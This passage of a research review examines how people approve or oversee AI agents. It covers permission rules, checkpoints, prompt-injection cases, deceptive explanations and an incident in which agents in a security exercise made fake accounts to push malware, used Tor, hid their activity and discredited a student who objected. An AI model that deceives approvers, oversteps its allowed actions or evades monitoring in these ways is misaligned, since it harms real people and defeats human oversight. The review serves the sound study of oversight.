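After statistical adjustment, people with their own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved each action. The 14.5-point gap between own rules and automated review was less certain and was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. All three groups allowed most necessary actions.

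The rules failed mainly because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140, which put most decisions off until the agent made its request. Participants usually approved these requests. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, people approved 133 individually, and 15 went through under "allow" rules. Even for private information, where "never" would have blocked two overreach actions and nothing useful, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask".

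It is less clear why people with rules approved a larger share of the requests they saw. Selection could explain part of the difference, since anyone who had chosen "never" did not see the request, and those who did see it may already have been more permissive. But selection can't explain why the group let through more overreach in total, because that total includes everyone in the group. Perhaps people who had set a rule felt they had already dealt with the risk. Yan did not test this, but found that all three groups felt about equally in control.

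Yan later recruited extra participants only for the rules group, so the final groups were not fully random. Among the 94 people from the original random assignment, the gap was larger, at 25.0 points. A more serious objection is that overreach is not always harmful or unwelcome. Most participants in every group let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, and a real traveller might have welcomed the call. The study was also a simulation, so no one stood to lose money or privacy. Still, participants in the rules group approved 24 of the 56 overreach requests of a kind they had earlier said the assistant should never carry out.

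In the group with automated review, the model passed every overreach action to the participant, so these actions made up seven of the ten prompts, compared with seven of 18 when people had to review every action. Participants also spent longer on each prompt, about 12 seconds instead of eight. Yet this group blocked slightly less overreach, although the difference may be due to chance. It should have blocked more if approvers fail mainly because useful prompts get lost among needless ones. A session of about 11 minutes leaves little time for habituation, so reducing the number of prompts might help more over a full working day, but it won't help people who read a request and see nothing wrong with it.

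Automated review will also fail to refer some requests that a person should see. Yan cites a stress test of Claude Code's auto mode in which the user's instructions were deliberately ambiguous and automated permission systems missed some actions that went too far.

Unlike Yan's participants, developers who write rules often choose "allow". About half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version have written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and according to Anthropic, many of these rules in effect allow any command. Somebody who answers prompts all day has a stronger reason to choose "allow" than somebody who has just started using the system. Neither "ask" nor a very broad "allow" sets a limit that holds when the approver isn't paying attention. Only a "never" rule can do that, and it has to be narrow enough that people are willing to choose it, such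 as a ban on sending files outside the company.

### Plans and checkpoints

Approving a plan reduces the number of decisions without requiring people to foresee every kind of action. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four forms of oversight with 48 people whose agents operated live websites. Agents took fewer problematic actions when people supervised through a plan, but plan-based oversight did much less to help people correct such actions once they were visible. Planning seems to work mostly by preventing misunderstandings, which fits how often Claude Code users send plans back.

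Approving a plan in advance prevents harm only if the agent follows the plan. In the invoice case, before the agent read the vendor's note, the user might have approved a plan to reconcile the invoices, calculate the totals and send them to the auditor. The agent's later request to send report.csv would still have matched the last step, and a user who remembered approving that step might have checked the file even less carefully. Plan approval would have protected the data only if a person or another program had compared the file's contents with the plan.

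An agent's account of what it has done can't replace that comparison. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) watched eight people supervise commercial agents and found that the agents' most common error was listing one action but carrying out another. One agent listed 4 July as the start date of a trip but selected 9 July on the screen.

Zhou and colleagues then worked out when an agent should stop and ask for confirmation during a long task. Frequent checks waste time if the agent is doing well. If the user checks only at the end, an early mistake may spoil everything that follows. When people found a wrong result, they typically went back through the steps to find the first mistake, told the agent how to correct it and waited while it redid the rest. The model uses the time that each part takes. Suppose each step succeeds with probability q, and the user checks after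 n steps. Leaving out the time needed to explain the correction, the expected cost of the check and any repair is roughly

t_confirm + Σ q^(m − 1)(1 − q)[m × t_inspect + (n − m + 1) × t_redo],

where the sum runs over m from 1 to n. The term q^(m − 1)(1 − q) is the probability that the first mistake occurs at step m. The user then has to inspect m steps, and the agent has to redo the n − m + 1 steps from the mistake onwards. This version ignores any further mistakes while the agent redoes its work. The full model allows for them and lets every step have its own success rate and times. It finds the best checkpoints by working backwards from the end of the task.

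Suppose a task has ten steps, each with a 90% chance of success. A confirmation takes ten seconds, inspecting a step takes three seconds and redoing one takes 20. The simplified formula gives these expected times when the checks are spread as evenly as possible.

| Number of checks | Expected time for checks and repairs |
|---|---|
| 1, at the end | 102 s |
| 2 | 79 s |
| 3 | 76 s |
| 5 | 83 s |
| 10, after every step | 123 s |

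Zhou and colleagues tested their model's schedules with 48 people, who supervised simulated agents doing online shopping, editing images and playing a cooking game. Compared with a single check at the end, the schedules cut the average task time by 13.54%, from 265 to 229 seconds, and 81% of participants preferred them. The schedules saved about 29% of the time when the agent's mistake came early, but the extra checks made the task 4.5% longer when it came late.

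The study measured time, not safety, and its baseline was a check at the end rather than approval of every action. The model also assumes that a user who checks will always recognise a mistake, but participants in the preliminary study missed even ordinary errors in five of 40 trials. At the catch rates that Dissanayake and colleagues found for silent defects, many checks would take time and still miss the fault. Worse, the model treats every step before a successful check as correct, so if the user misses a fault once, nobody looks for it again.

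A compromised advisor also makes the success rates behind the schedule less trustworthy. The model schedules fewer checks where an agent has been reliable, and an attacker may target those steps. Even an accurate success rate would not be enough for actions that can't be undone. The model's repair cost is the time it takes to repeat some steps, but repeating steps can't take back a file that the agent has already sent to the auditor. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding money and risk to the costs, and considering compulsory checks before high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent appears to be. Under that rule, the agent would have to ask before sending report.csv, and the user would still have to open the file to check it.

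## Advice that is wrong on purpose

Researchers chose most of the faults in the experiments described so far, but they rarely chose them to get past the approver. The command that Anthropic showed to its testers was, if anything, easy to recognise as dangerous. An attacker would choose faults that the approver is likely to miss, and an AI system with aims of its own might do the same. These faults could be harder to catch than the experiments suggest, though some could be easier, because a fault meant to serve an aim can only be placed where it would serve that aim.

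An AI system's accidental errors occur on cases that are hard for the system, but these may be easy for the human approver. In the radiographers' experiment, the AI system was wrong on X-rays that people found easier than the rest, and an attacker would have no reason to pick those. An attacker can also wait until the system has a record of correct advice, similar to the ten correct suggestions at the start of the mammography study. Students in the life-support experiment checked more carefully after an early failure, but people approving a compromised system's advice may never see such a failure.

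A compromised advisor can also offer plausible reasons for a bad recommendation. Language models give plausible reasons for their unintended mistakes too, so compromised and uncompromised advisors differ less in this respect than they might seem to.

The attacker's aim limits these advantages. An attacker who wanted the supplier invoices would have to send the rows to an address they controlled, and the prompt would show that address. Sending report.csv to the auditor does the attacker little good, which is part of the reason it is hard to spot.

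### What an attacker would choose

Suppose an attacker controls what a payment system proposes and can make one attempt. The table gives invented figures for three faults. The last column assumes that being caught costs the attacker $5,000, for example because the company cuts off access that took work to obtain.

| Fault | Gain if approved | Catch rate | Average gain | Average gain if a catch costs $5,000 |
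|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment to an unknown account | $20,000 | 90% | $2,000 | −$2,500 |
| Inflated invoice from an accomplice | $6,000 | 40% | $3,600 | $1,600 |
| Recommendation of a slightly worse supplier | $1,000 | 5% | $950 | $700 |

If these faults happened by accident and equally often, the approver would catch 45% of them. An attacker who knew the figures would choose the inflated invoice, which the approver catches 40% of the time. The approver notices a slightly worse supplier much less often, but that fault earns the attacker too little money to be the best choice.

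Suppose the company improves its checks and catches 80% of inflated invoices. With the $5,000 penalty, an inflated invoice would cost the attacker $2,800 on average, so the attacker switches to recommending a worse supplier. The catch rate falls from 40% to 5%. But if the company loses what the attacker gains, its average loss also falls, from $3,600 to $950 per attempt. A better safeguard can have a lower catch rate once attackers adapt.

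The calculation assumes that the attacker knows where the approver is weak. An attacker who knows nothing about this has to guess, and may get past the approver no more often than accidental faults would.

Hossain and colleagues compared requests that were wrong on their face, such as a transfer to a forbidden recipient, with requests that were wrong only because of earlier steps, such as the one to send report.csv. Forty of their volunteers could see the user's original restriction and the agent's full history of actions. They approved 17 of the 80 requests that were wrong on their face (21%) and 51 of the 160 that depended on earlier steps (32%). The difference is in the expected direction, but it could be due to chance.

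Their study also comes close to directly testing attackers who adapt, although the reviewer was a computer program. The program tracked where each file's contents came from and compared the agent's next action with the user's restriction. It detected 69 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, and 60 of 80 when Hossain and colleagues used an adaptive attack strategy. In a separate set of 120 runs, the number of harmful actions that got past the program rose from 6 to 12. The strategy was fixed in advance, so an attacker who could keep adjusting it might do better. There is no comparable figure for human reviewers.

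### Plausible reasons for wrong answers

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI*, tested how much more convincing an AI's wrong verdict becomes when it comes with a false explanation. Each of their 1,192 participants rated 20 statements on a scale from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, an AI system labeled the statement true or false, and the participant could revise the rating. About half of these verdicts were wrong. Some participants saw only the verdict, while others also saw an explanation generated by GPT-3, an early language model. Roughly half the participants rated news headlines, and the rest rated trivia. The main results come from the headline group, about 600 people.

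A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72. The explanation increased the verdict's effect by a little over 40%, but most of the harm came from the verdict.

Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.29 points for false headlines and 0.40 for true ones. Danry and colleagues did not preregister this comparison. They suggest that deceptive explanations may have more effect because of the novelty and emotional content that help false news spread. A simpler possibility is that participants already had some idea which headlines were true. Honest explanations would then often confirm what they believed, leaving little room for change, while deceptive ones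 would contradict it.

Deceptive explanations raised belief in false headlines by 0.35 points less when they were logically invalid, meaning that they would not have supported the verdict even if they were true. An example is arguing that a supplier is honest because its website is new. For true headlines, validity made no significant difference. A capable advisor would presumably avoid such obvious errors in logic anyway.

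Personal traits protected participants less. Those who did better on a test of resisting the first answer that comes to mind were not significantly harder to mislead. Those who said they knew more about a topic believed false headlines slightly more when the headlines came with a deceptive explanation. These results come from one set of 28 headlines, each with one honest and one deceptive explanation. The trivia items also call for some caution, because one of the paper's examples treats "The black box in a plane is black" as true and an explanation that the box is orange as deceptive, when flight recorders are in fact orange.

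*Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger et al., 2025) tested persuasion in live conversations during an online quiz. A persuader tried to steer each quiz taker towards a right or wrong answer. The persuader was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024, or a person with a financial incentive to succeed. The model persuaded people more often than the humans did, whether it argued for right or wrong answers. When it argued for wrong answers, quiz takers became less accurate and earned less, so having money at stake did not fully protect them. Newer models are far more capable, but that does not show how much more persuasive they are.

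Even without an attacker, an AI system might learn to mislead approvers if its developers train it on what people approve of. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) reported that such training made a model more convincing but no more accurate. Evaluators with only a few minutes per task became more likely to accept wrong answers, by about 24 percentage points on questions about a text and 18 on programming problems. This evidence now looks weak, because in 2025 Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reported serious errors in the experiments' code that had made the training unrealistic. When they corrected the errors in one experiment, they did not find the effect. Developers who reward approval instead of correctness still create an incentive to mislead, but these figures are not a reliable measure of its effect.

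Participants who judged headlines had little to rely on except their own knowledge and the advisor's claims. Approvers are often better placed because they can open the file or read the page that the advisor is describing, but getting them to look may be the harder problem.

### Working with a compromised agent

*Are You Sure?*, the largest experiment on this problem, recruited 303 people online, nearly 40% of whom worked in IT or other technical jobs. Each participant did three of nine tasks with an AI agent, such as choosing a job candidate, preparing a medical report or planning a trip. The researchers compromised the agent in every task. In one, a hidden note in a CV distorted the agent's ranking of the candidates. In another, the agent overstated one travel company's prices to favour its competitor. The researchers told participants to concentrate on the task and did not mention that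 the study was about deception.

Participants received one of three warnings: a general notice at the start, a small reminder beside each of the agent's replies, or an alert that interrupted them when the agent produced something suspicious. Afterwards, the researchers asked whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable, and counted "yes" and "unsure" as noticing. The rates were 8.6% with the notice, 20.0% with the reminder and 25.0% with the alert. Only 2.7% of those who saw the notice correctly described the attack.

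The paper describes the 8.6% as a share of participants, but it also reports that 85 of the 303 participants (28%) noticed an attack, so the lower percentages are probably shares of attacks, with three attacks per person. Either way, most attacks went unnoticed. Even when an alert interrupted people at the suspicious output, about three times in four they didn't report anything odd.

These percentages are not catch rates, because a participant could notice something strange and accept the agent's work anyway, or choose the better candidate after reading the CVs without ever suspecting the agent. Every task contained an attack, so it is unclear how often people would have said "unsure" about an honest agent. The paper also gives inconsistent group sizes for the comparison between warnings, with about 100 people per group in the text but 183, 60 and 60 in the tables.

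The alert helped much more on some tasks than on others.

| Task | Noticed with the notice | Noticed with the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Searching the web | 9.8% | 50% |
| Writing a cover letter | 6.3% | 40% |
| Answering email | 9.3% | 15% |
| Choosing transport for a trip | 7.9% | 15% |

The researchers attribute the difference to how hard the answers are to check. People can quickly see that a cover letter is poor or a search result is wrong, but checking a fare takes some work. The individual percentages are rough because, if the tables are correct, the alert group had only about 20 people per task. They still suggest that an attacker who could choose the task would do much better than the 25% average implies.

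Technical expertise gave no visible protection in *Are You Sure?*. With the general notice, experts noticed 6.8% of attacks and other users noticed 9.6%. The paper reports an "expert's paradox", in which experts were easier to deceive, but this difference is small enough to be due to chance. People who had said beforehand that they were good at spotting problems with AI did no better either, noticing 8.0% of attacks compared with 8.9% for those who were less sure.

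People who trusted the agent less while using it noticed 23.2% of attacks, compared with 7.0% for those who trusted it more. But noticing something wrong also lowers trust, so this difference doesn't show that making approvers more suspicious would help them notice attacks. In the same analysis, participants' trust in AI before the tasks did not predict whether they noticed attacks.

The researchers plausibly suggest that people miss so much because, once they have given an agent a job, they mainly want to know whether it is done. They may not wonder whether something is safe, as they might with an unexpected email. One participant said they missed the risk alerts because they were "more focused on solving problems". Volunteers in the approval experiment by Hossain and colleagues did better, perhaps because their only job was to approve or reject requests. However, the two studies measured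 different things, so comparing them does not show how much worse people do when they delegate.

### When a web page misleads the agent

In the tasks above, people mostly saw the agent's version of events. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied agents whose supervisors could see the source of the trouble. The agents clicked and typed as a person would, on websites containing 16 kinds of *dark pattern*, a design that manipulates visitors into choices they might not otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box. In one example, an agent was supposed to subscribe to somebody's posts, but a misleading question on the page led it to agree to personalised advertising as well, without asking the user.

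Tang and colleagues first tested six agents by themselves. The agents often failed to recognise the manipulation, and when they did recognise it, they tended to finish the task anyway instead of protecting the user. The researchers then compared people working alone, the best agent working alone, and people supervising that agent. Supervisors could watch each step, take control and hand it back.

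Supervision helped the agent avoid more of the manipulative designs, but some still worked. It also made supervisors work harder and focus on a narrower part of the screen. A supervisor following the agent's clicks may overlook a ticked box elsewhere on the page.

Tang and colleagues found that people and agents usually failed for different reasons. People fell for the designs out of habit or through mental shortcuts, while agents followed the procedure without noticing the problem. A person overseeing the agent may therefore catch a trick that the agent misses, but only if they see the page themselves. If the agent only reported that it had completed the subscription, its supervisor would have no reason to suspect that it had agreed to anything else.

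Unlike most attacks on agents, dark patterns are usually designed for human visitors. Someone who designed a page to mislead agents could hide the problem from the supervisor, so these results may overstate how well supervision would work against such an attacker. They may also understate how well it works in other cases, because years of clicking through tricky web pages may have taught people bad habits that they would not bring to an unfamiliar request.

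### A proposal that people refused

A case from July 2026 shows that requiring human approval can stop a deceptive proposal. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, was running exercises in which agents had to break into a simulated computer network and find a protected piece of data. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in ten of the 122 runs went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by agents using Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.

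In the most serious case, an agent submitted a change containing malicious code to an open-source project, where anyone can read the code and propose changes. The change could take effect only if a maintainer, one of the people who look after the code, accepted it. The agent looked up the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the change, but the maintainer refused.

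AISI says a human maintainer caught the malicious code, but SC World's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that Sinan Can Demir, a student in Texas, warned the maintainer that the change would install malware. The agent then tried to hide what it had done and used another fake account to discredit him. AISI also credits a member of the public, perhaps the same student, who was suspicious of the code and opened it in an isolated environment. The case is therefore better evidence for having several people review a proposal than for relying on one approver.

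The attack on Demir shows another way that deliberate faults differ from accidental ones, because an agent, unlike a broken gauge, can answer an objection and cast doubt on the person who raised it. Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher quoted by Carrier Management (2026), said the incident "crossed the line from autonomous hacking to interactive deception".

The agent was a compromised advisor, but no hostile party controlled it. AISI concludes that it was trying to complete the exercise and that its deception was a by-product. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off filters that normally block dangerous activity. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the agent believe that it could not succeed within the rules. The mistake does not fully explain what happened, since agents sometimes behaved this way even when they had the instructions they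 needed.

AISI said in August that it could not be certain when the agent understood that it was affecting the real world. In October, AISI and Anthropic published further analyses. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agent had continued even after being told that its targets were real. Anthropic called the episode "a serious failure of alignment" and said that when it replayed the situation with newer models, they began the same attack far less often.

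The maintainer had advantages over the participants in *Are You Sure?*. The proposal came from a stranger rather than an assistant the maintainer had given a job, so the maintainer had no history of useful work to base trust on. The maintainer could also inspect the code, whatever the fake accounts said about it. They might have approved the same code more readily if they had asked their own agent to write it.

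The deception also left traces that an honest mistake would not have. The agent created accounts, edited its earlier activity to look harmless, and used Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The activity began on 25 July. AISI's security team noticed data leaving through Tor on 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour. The team relied on general security monitoring because nobody had set up a system to watch the agents for this kind of behaviour as they worked.

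The shutdown mattered because exposing the attempt on the project's page did not end it. After people challenged the proposal, the agent considered continuing under a new identity. One agent also left public instructions for reusing its accounts, and agents in later runs found and used them. The maintainer could refuse the change but could not switch the agent off. AISI could, but it had not yet noticed the problem.

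AISI's investigation found no resulting real-world harm, which AISI attributes partly to human judgement and ordinary security practice. But AISI says that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases, and that avoiding it depended on people's vigilance rather than a technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

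## Explanations and displays of evidence

The maintainer who refused the agent's malicious change could inspect the code itself. Many approvers rely more on what the system shows them beside the recommendation, such as a written reason, highlighted words, a confidence score, links to sources or a log of the agent's actions. Designers hope that a faulty recommendation will come with a visibly faulty explanation, and that the approver will notice.

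An explanation can change how much a check costs or how likely a fault seems. Suppose a clerk believes that one payment in 1,000 is wrong and that a $10 check therefore prevents an average loss of $8. If the system displays the purchase order next to the invoice, a check might take only $1 of the clerk's time, and checking every payment makes sense. If the system instead adds a note that the company has often paid this supplier before, the clerk may think that only one payment in 2,000 is wrong, so a check seems to prevent an average loss of only $4. The note may be true and relevant, but it makes the clerk less likely to check the payment without making it any easier to check.

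### Written reasons, highlights and confidence scores

Many early studies found that people made better decisions when an AI system explained its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noted that the AI systems in these studies were more accurate than the people they advised. In one study, people identifying fake hotel reviews were 51.1% accurate alone and 74.6% accurate with the system's help, while the system alone was 87.0% accurate. An explanation that merely persuaded people to follow the system more often would have improved their results.

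Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. Everyone who had AI help saw a recommendation and a confidence score. Some also saw highlighted phrases in the review, or a short written argument for the recommended answer to the logic question.

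On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI system was right 84%. People who saw the system's recommendation and score were right 89% of the time, or 88% when highlights were added. No form of explanation significantly improved accuracy over showing the recommendation and score alone in any of the three tasks. Explanations made people more likely to accept the recommendation whether or not it was right, so gains in accuracy when the system was right tended to be offset by losses when it was wrong. Book reviews were an exception, as highlights improved accuracy by 5% when the system was wrong. Most people could judge those reviews correctly by themselves, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants noticed the system's mistakes and learned to rely on it less.

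Poor explanations probably did not cause the overall result, because highlights that a researcher chose by hand did not significantly improve accuracy either. Few participants seem to have used the explanations to check the system's reasoning. In a sample of participants' accounts of how they had worked, only about 5% mentioned doing so.

The confidence score was more useful. The AI system got eight of the 50 book reviews wrong, and seven of those were among the 25 on which it was least confident. Someone who carefully read only those 25 could have caught nearly all its mistakes with half the work. Some participants did something similar, accepting any recommendation above a confidence threshold such as 85%. But anyone following this rule accepts every mistake the system makes with high confidence, and a compromised advisor that sets its own score could put all its faulty recommendations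 above the threshold. Even without an attacker, the system's raw scores did not match how often it was right, and the researchers had to correct them before the experiment.

Bansal and colleagues also tried showing the evidence for the second most likely answer whenever the AI system's confidence was low. This made people agree with the system less in those cases, but did not significantly improve their accuracy. People who doubted the system's answer still had to work out the right one.

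### Heatmaps from a biased model

An explanation might be more useful if it revealed that a model was relying on the wrong thing. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was causing patients' breathing problems, with help from ordinary AI models in some cases and deliberately biased ones in others. One biased model, for example, rated pneumonia as likely in any patient aged 80 or over. About half the clinicians also saw a heatmap, a coloured overlay marking the areas of the chest X-ray that most influenced the prediction.

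Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how far this changed with each kind of help.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps appeared to undo about two points of the damage from the biased models, but the difference was not statistically significant. The confidence interval runs from 2.7 points of further harm to 7.2 points of benefit, so the heatmaps may have helped somewhat but are unlikely to have restored the clinicians' original accuracy.

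The heatmaps did reveal the problem. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows one in which the marked areas lie outside the lungs, on bones whose density reflects the patient's age. The patient did not have pneumonia, but some clinicians still diagnosed it. To benefit from such a heatmap, they had to realise that bones are irrelevant to pneumonia, infer that the prediction was worthless, and then make the diagnosis without it. The heatmap could help with the first two steps but not the third.

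Heatmaps don't seem to add much to good predictions. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and highlighting. The gain from highlighting was not statistically significant.

### When an explanation makes checking cheap

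Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, got a more encouraging result in five experiments with a total of 731 participants. Participants had to find which of four exits a maze led to. An AI system suggested an exit and was wrong one time in five. Some participants also saw a highlighted path from the start to the suggested exit. When the suggestion was wrong, this path went through a wall.

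The highlighted path made no clear difference in small and medium-sized mazes, but it reduced over-reliance in the largest, which had 50 rows and 50 columns. Following a line to see whether it crosses a wall is much quicker than solving a maze of that size. When the researchers instead described the path in words, as a long list of lefts, rights, ups and downs, people over-relied on the system as much as they did with no explanation. The list contained the same information but was hard to use. When the researchers turned the line blue after it crossed a wall, nobody accepted a wrong suggestion, though only 15 people saw that version.

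People also over-relied less when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. The checking inequality predicts this, since a mistake cost them more.

Fok and Weld (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2023) argue that an explanation improves decisions only as far as it lets a person verify the recommendation, which reconciles these results with the disappointing ones. They compare a good explanation to the solution of a hard mathematical problem, which may take a long time to find but little time to check. For example, finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 is right.

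Highlighted phrases do not let a person verify an AI's judgment of a review, because a review may contain warm phrases and still be negative overall. A heatmap does not allow verification either, since it shows which parts of an image the model used, not whether the patient is ill. Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanation allowed verification. In the five where it did, people working with AI did better than people or AI alone. In 21 of the other 24, they did not. In the remaining three, they did better, but it was unclear whether the explanation contributed.

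The pattern is probably less consistent than it looks, because Fok and Weld classified the studies themselves and already knew the results. They also acknowledge that verifiability is a matter of degree. Verifiability also depends partly on the approver. Ziadeh and Knoche report that experts rely less on explanations of single recommendations because they can often judge the raw data directly.

A recommendation can be sound even if its explanation is faulty. If an AI recommends a maze exit and justifies it with a path that crosses a wall, that path is impossible, but another might reach the same exit. An approver who rejects every recommendation that has a faulty explanation will therefore reject some sound ones.

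### Reasons, sources and doubts from language models

A language model can write a fluent argument for almost any answer. The argument usually gives evidence that the answer is correct, but that evidence may have little to do with how the model arrived at the answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions with answers from a fictitious assistant. They varied whether each answer was right and whether it came with an explanation or clickable sources. Explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. Sources increased reliance on right answers, though not as much as explanations did, and reduced reliance on wrong ones.

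People relied less on wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves than on wrong answers with no explanation. Contradictions can therefore help attentive readers catch a careless advisor. But a compromised advisor might well avoid contradictions, or might have none to avoid if it consistently supports a single false claim.

Sources are a better safeguard, but only if people open them, and Kim and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people rarely did. They also found that either an explanation or sources made people more confident and less inclined to ask a follow-up question, so links may reassure people who never click on them. The advisor also chooses the links. In the invoice case, the agent could have cited the vendor's note as its reason for attaching the raw rows, and a user who opened the note would have seen that it supported the agent. A link to the user's own instruction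 would have been far more useful.

Some evidence suggests that doctors diagnose more accurately when they see a model's reasoning. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each. Some had no AI help, and the others saw GPT-4's diagnosis in one of three forms: a plain answer, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short reasons, or an answer with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the plain answer.

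When the model's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists in a study by Spitzer and colleagues followed the diagnosis 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with the plain answer. These figures don't support the study's conclusion that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors. The step-by-step diagnoses were also more often right (80% against 75%). An analysis that adjusted for the model's accuracy still favoured the reasoning, so it may have helped radiologists accept correct diagnoses. But the advantage was not significant in cases where all three versions were equally right or equally wrong.

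The ranked list did worst, although doctors are trained to consider several diagnoses. Radiologists followed its first diagnosis 80.0% of the time when both that diagnosis and the accompanying reason were wrong. The three versions did not all make their mistakes on the same cases, so harder cases may explain part of the gap. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a similar problem on questions where a model had low confidence. People who saw the model's two leading answers adopted its suggestion 77.0% of the time when it was right and 61.0% when it was wrong. People who answered smaller parts of a question without seeing the model's answers showed no such sign of over-reliance.

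*Is That Clear?* (2026) also cites evidence that people rely less on an answer when the model expresses doubt in the first person, such as "I'm not certain". In an experiment reported in *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), however, most of the ways models disputed a false statement did not reliably make clear to readers that it was inaccurate. People rated the statement's accuracy before and after reading a model's response to it. The researchers tested objections that were indirect or mixed with agreement, which are easy to overlook. Plainer language would help an honest model communicate its doubts, but a compromised model could still omit them.

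### Logs of what an agent did

An approver who reviews an agent's finished work may have to read dozens of steps. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people do this with Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, participants had the agent work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of those ten, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, and only three of the six participants noticed. The log contained the information they needed, among a lot of repetitive text.

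The researchers then tried three ways of summarising the log: a flowchart, a paragraph with links to screenshots, and a checklist of the task's requirements with the assumptions the agent had made. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong results with the flowchart, 52% with the paragraph and 65% with the checklist. The tasks differed between summaries, so these figures are only roughly comparable. People who accepted a wrong result often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart can show that an agent opened the right website and compared the prices there, but not that it read the price from the wrong row.

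For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the checklist into the full log, so that clicking on a requirement brought up the relevant text and screenshot. They compared this display with the ordinary log and reported the differences as Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

| | Ordinary log | New display | Hedges' g |
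|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken when participants found an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 |
| Share of results judged correctly | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 |
| Confidence when participants missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 |

With only 12 people, all these effects are uncertain. The interval for time is consistent with no effect, and the one for confidence only just excludes it. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong results with each display, so the small gain in accuracy came entirely from participants rejecting two fewer correct results.

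The checklist itself may explain the extra confidence. The researchers filled it in from the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met still got a green check mark. The checklist made the agent's claims faster to read but no more reliable. Similarly, in the first study, a participant read in the log that the agent had put three items in an online shopping cart and believed it, although the browser showed only two.

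### Evidence from a separate record

Hossain and colleagues, who devised the invoice case, designed an approval display, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, that does not use the agent's account of its actions. A separate program, which the researchers tested against an adaptive attack strategy, records each action with the actual files, recipients and effects, and never reads that account. A new file inherits the history of everything the agent used to make it, even if the agent copied only part of it. The raw invoice rows therefore stay in the recorded history of report.csv, whatever the agent calls the file.

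Hossain and colleagues based the display on four principles. It repeats the user's restriction word for word, so the approver doesn't have to remember having asked for totals only. It shows the exact action to be approved, and the system checks again if any detail changes after the approver has reviewed it. It states the combined effect of this action and the relevant earlier steps, which in the invoice case is that the attachment "was built from raw invoice rows" and would go to the auditor. It links every claim to the recorded events that support it and marks any gaps in the evidence. The display does not label the request a violation, so the approver still has to compare the effect with the restriction.

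To test the design, the researchers divided 80 volunteers equally among four displays. Each person decided on 12 requests, half of them malicious, for a total of 960 decisions. The first group saw the conventional prompt with its short description, and the second also saw the exact details of the action. The third saw those details, the user's restriction and a complete chronological log. The fourth saw the Ledger, which contained the same facts as the log but organised them around the consequence. The last column of the table gives each group's d′, which measures how well the group told faulty requests from sound ones.

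| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 1.3 |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 1.4 |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 1.6 |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 1.8 |

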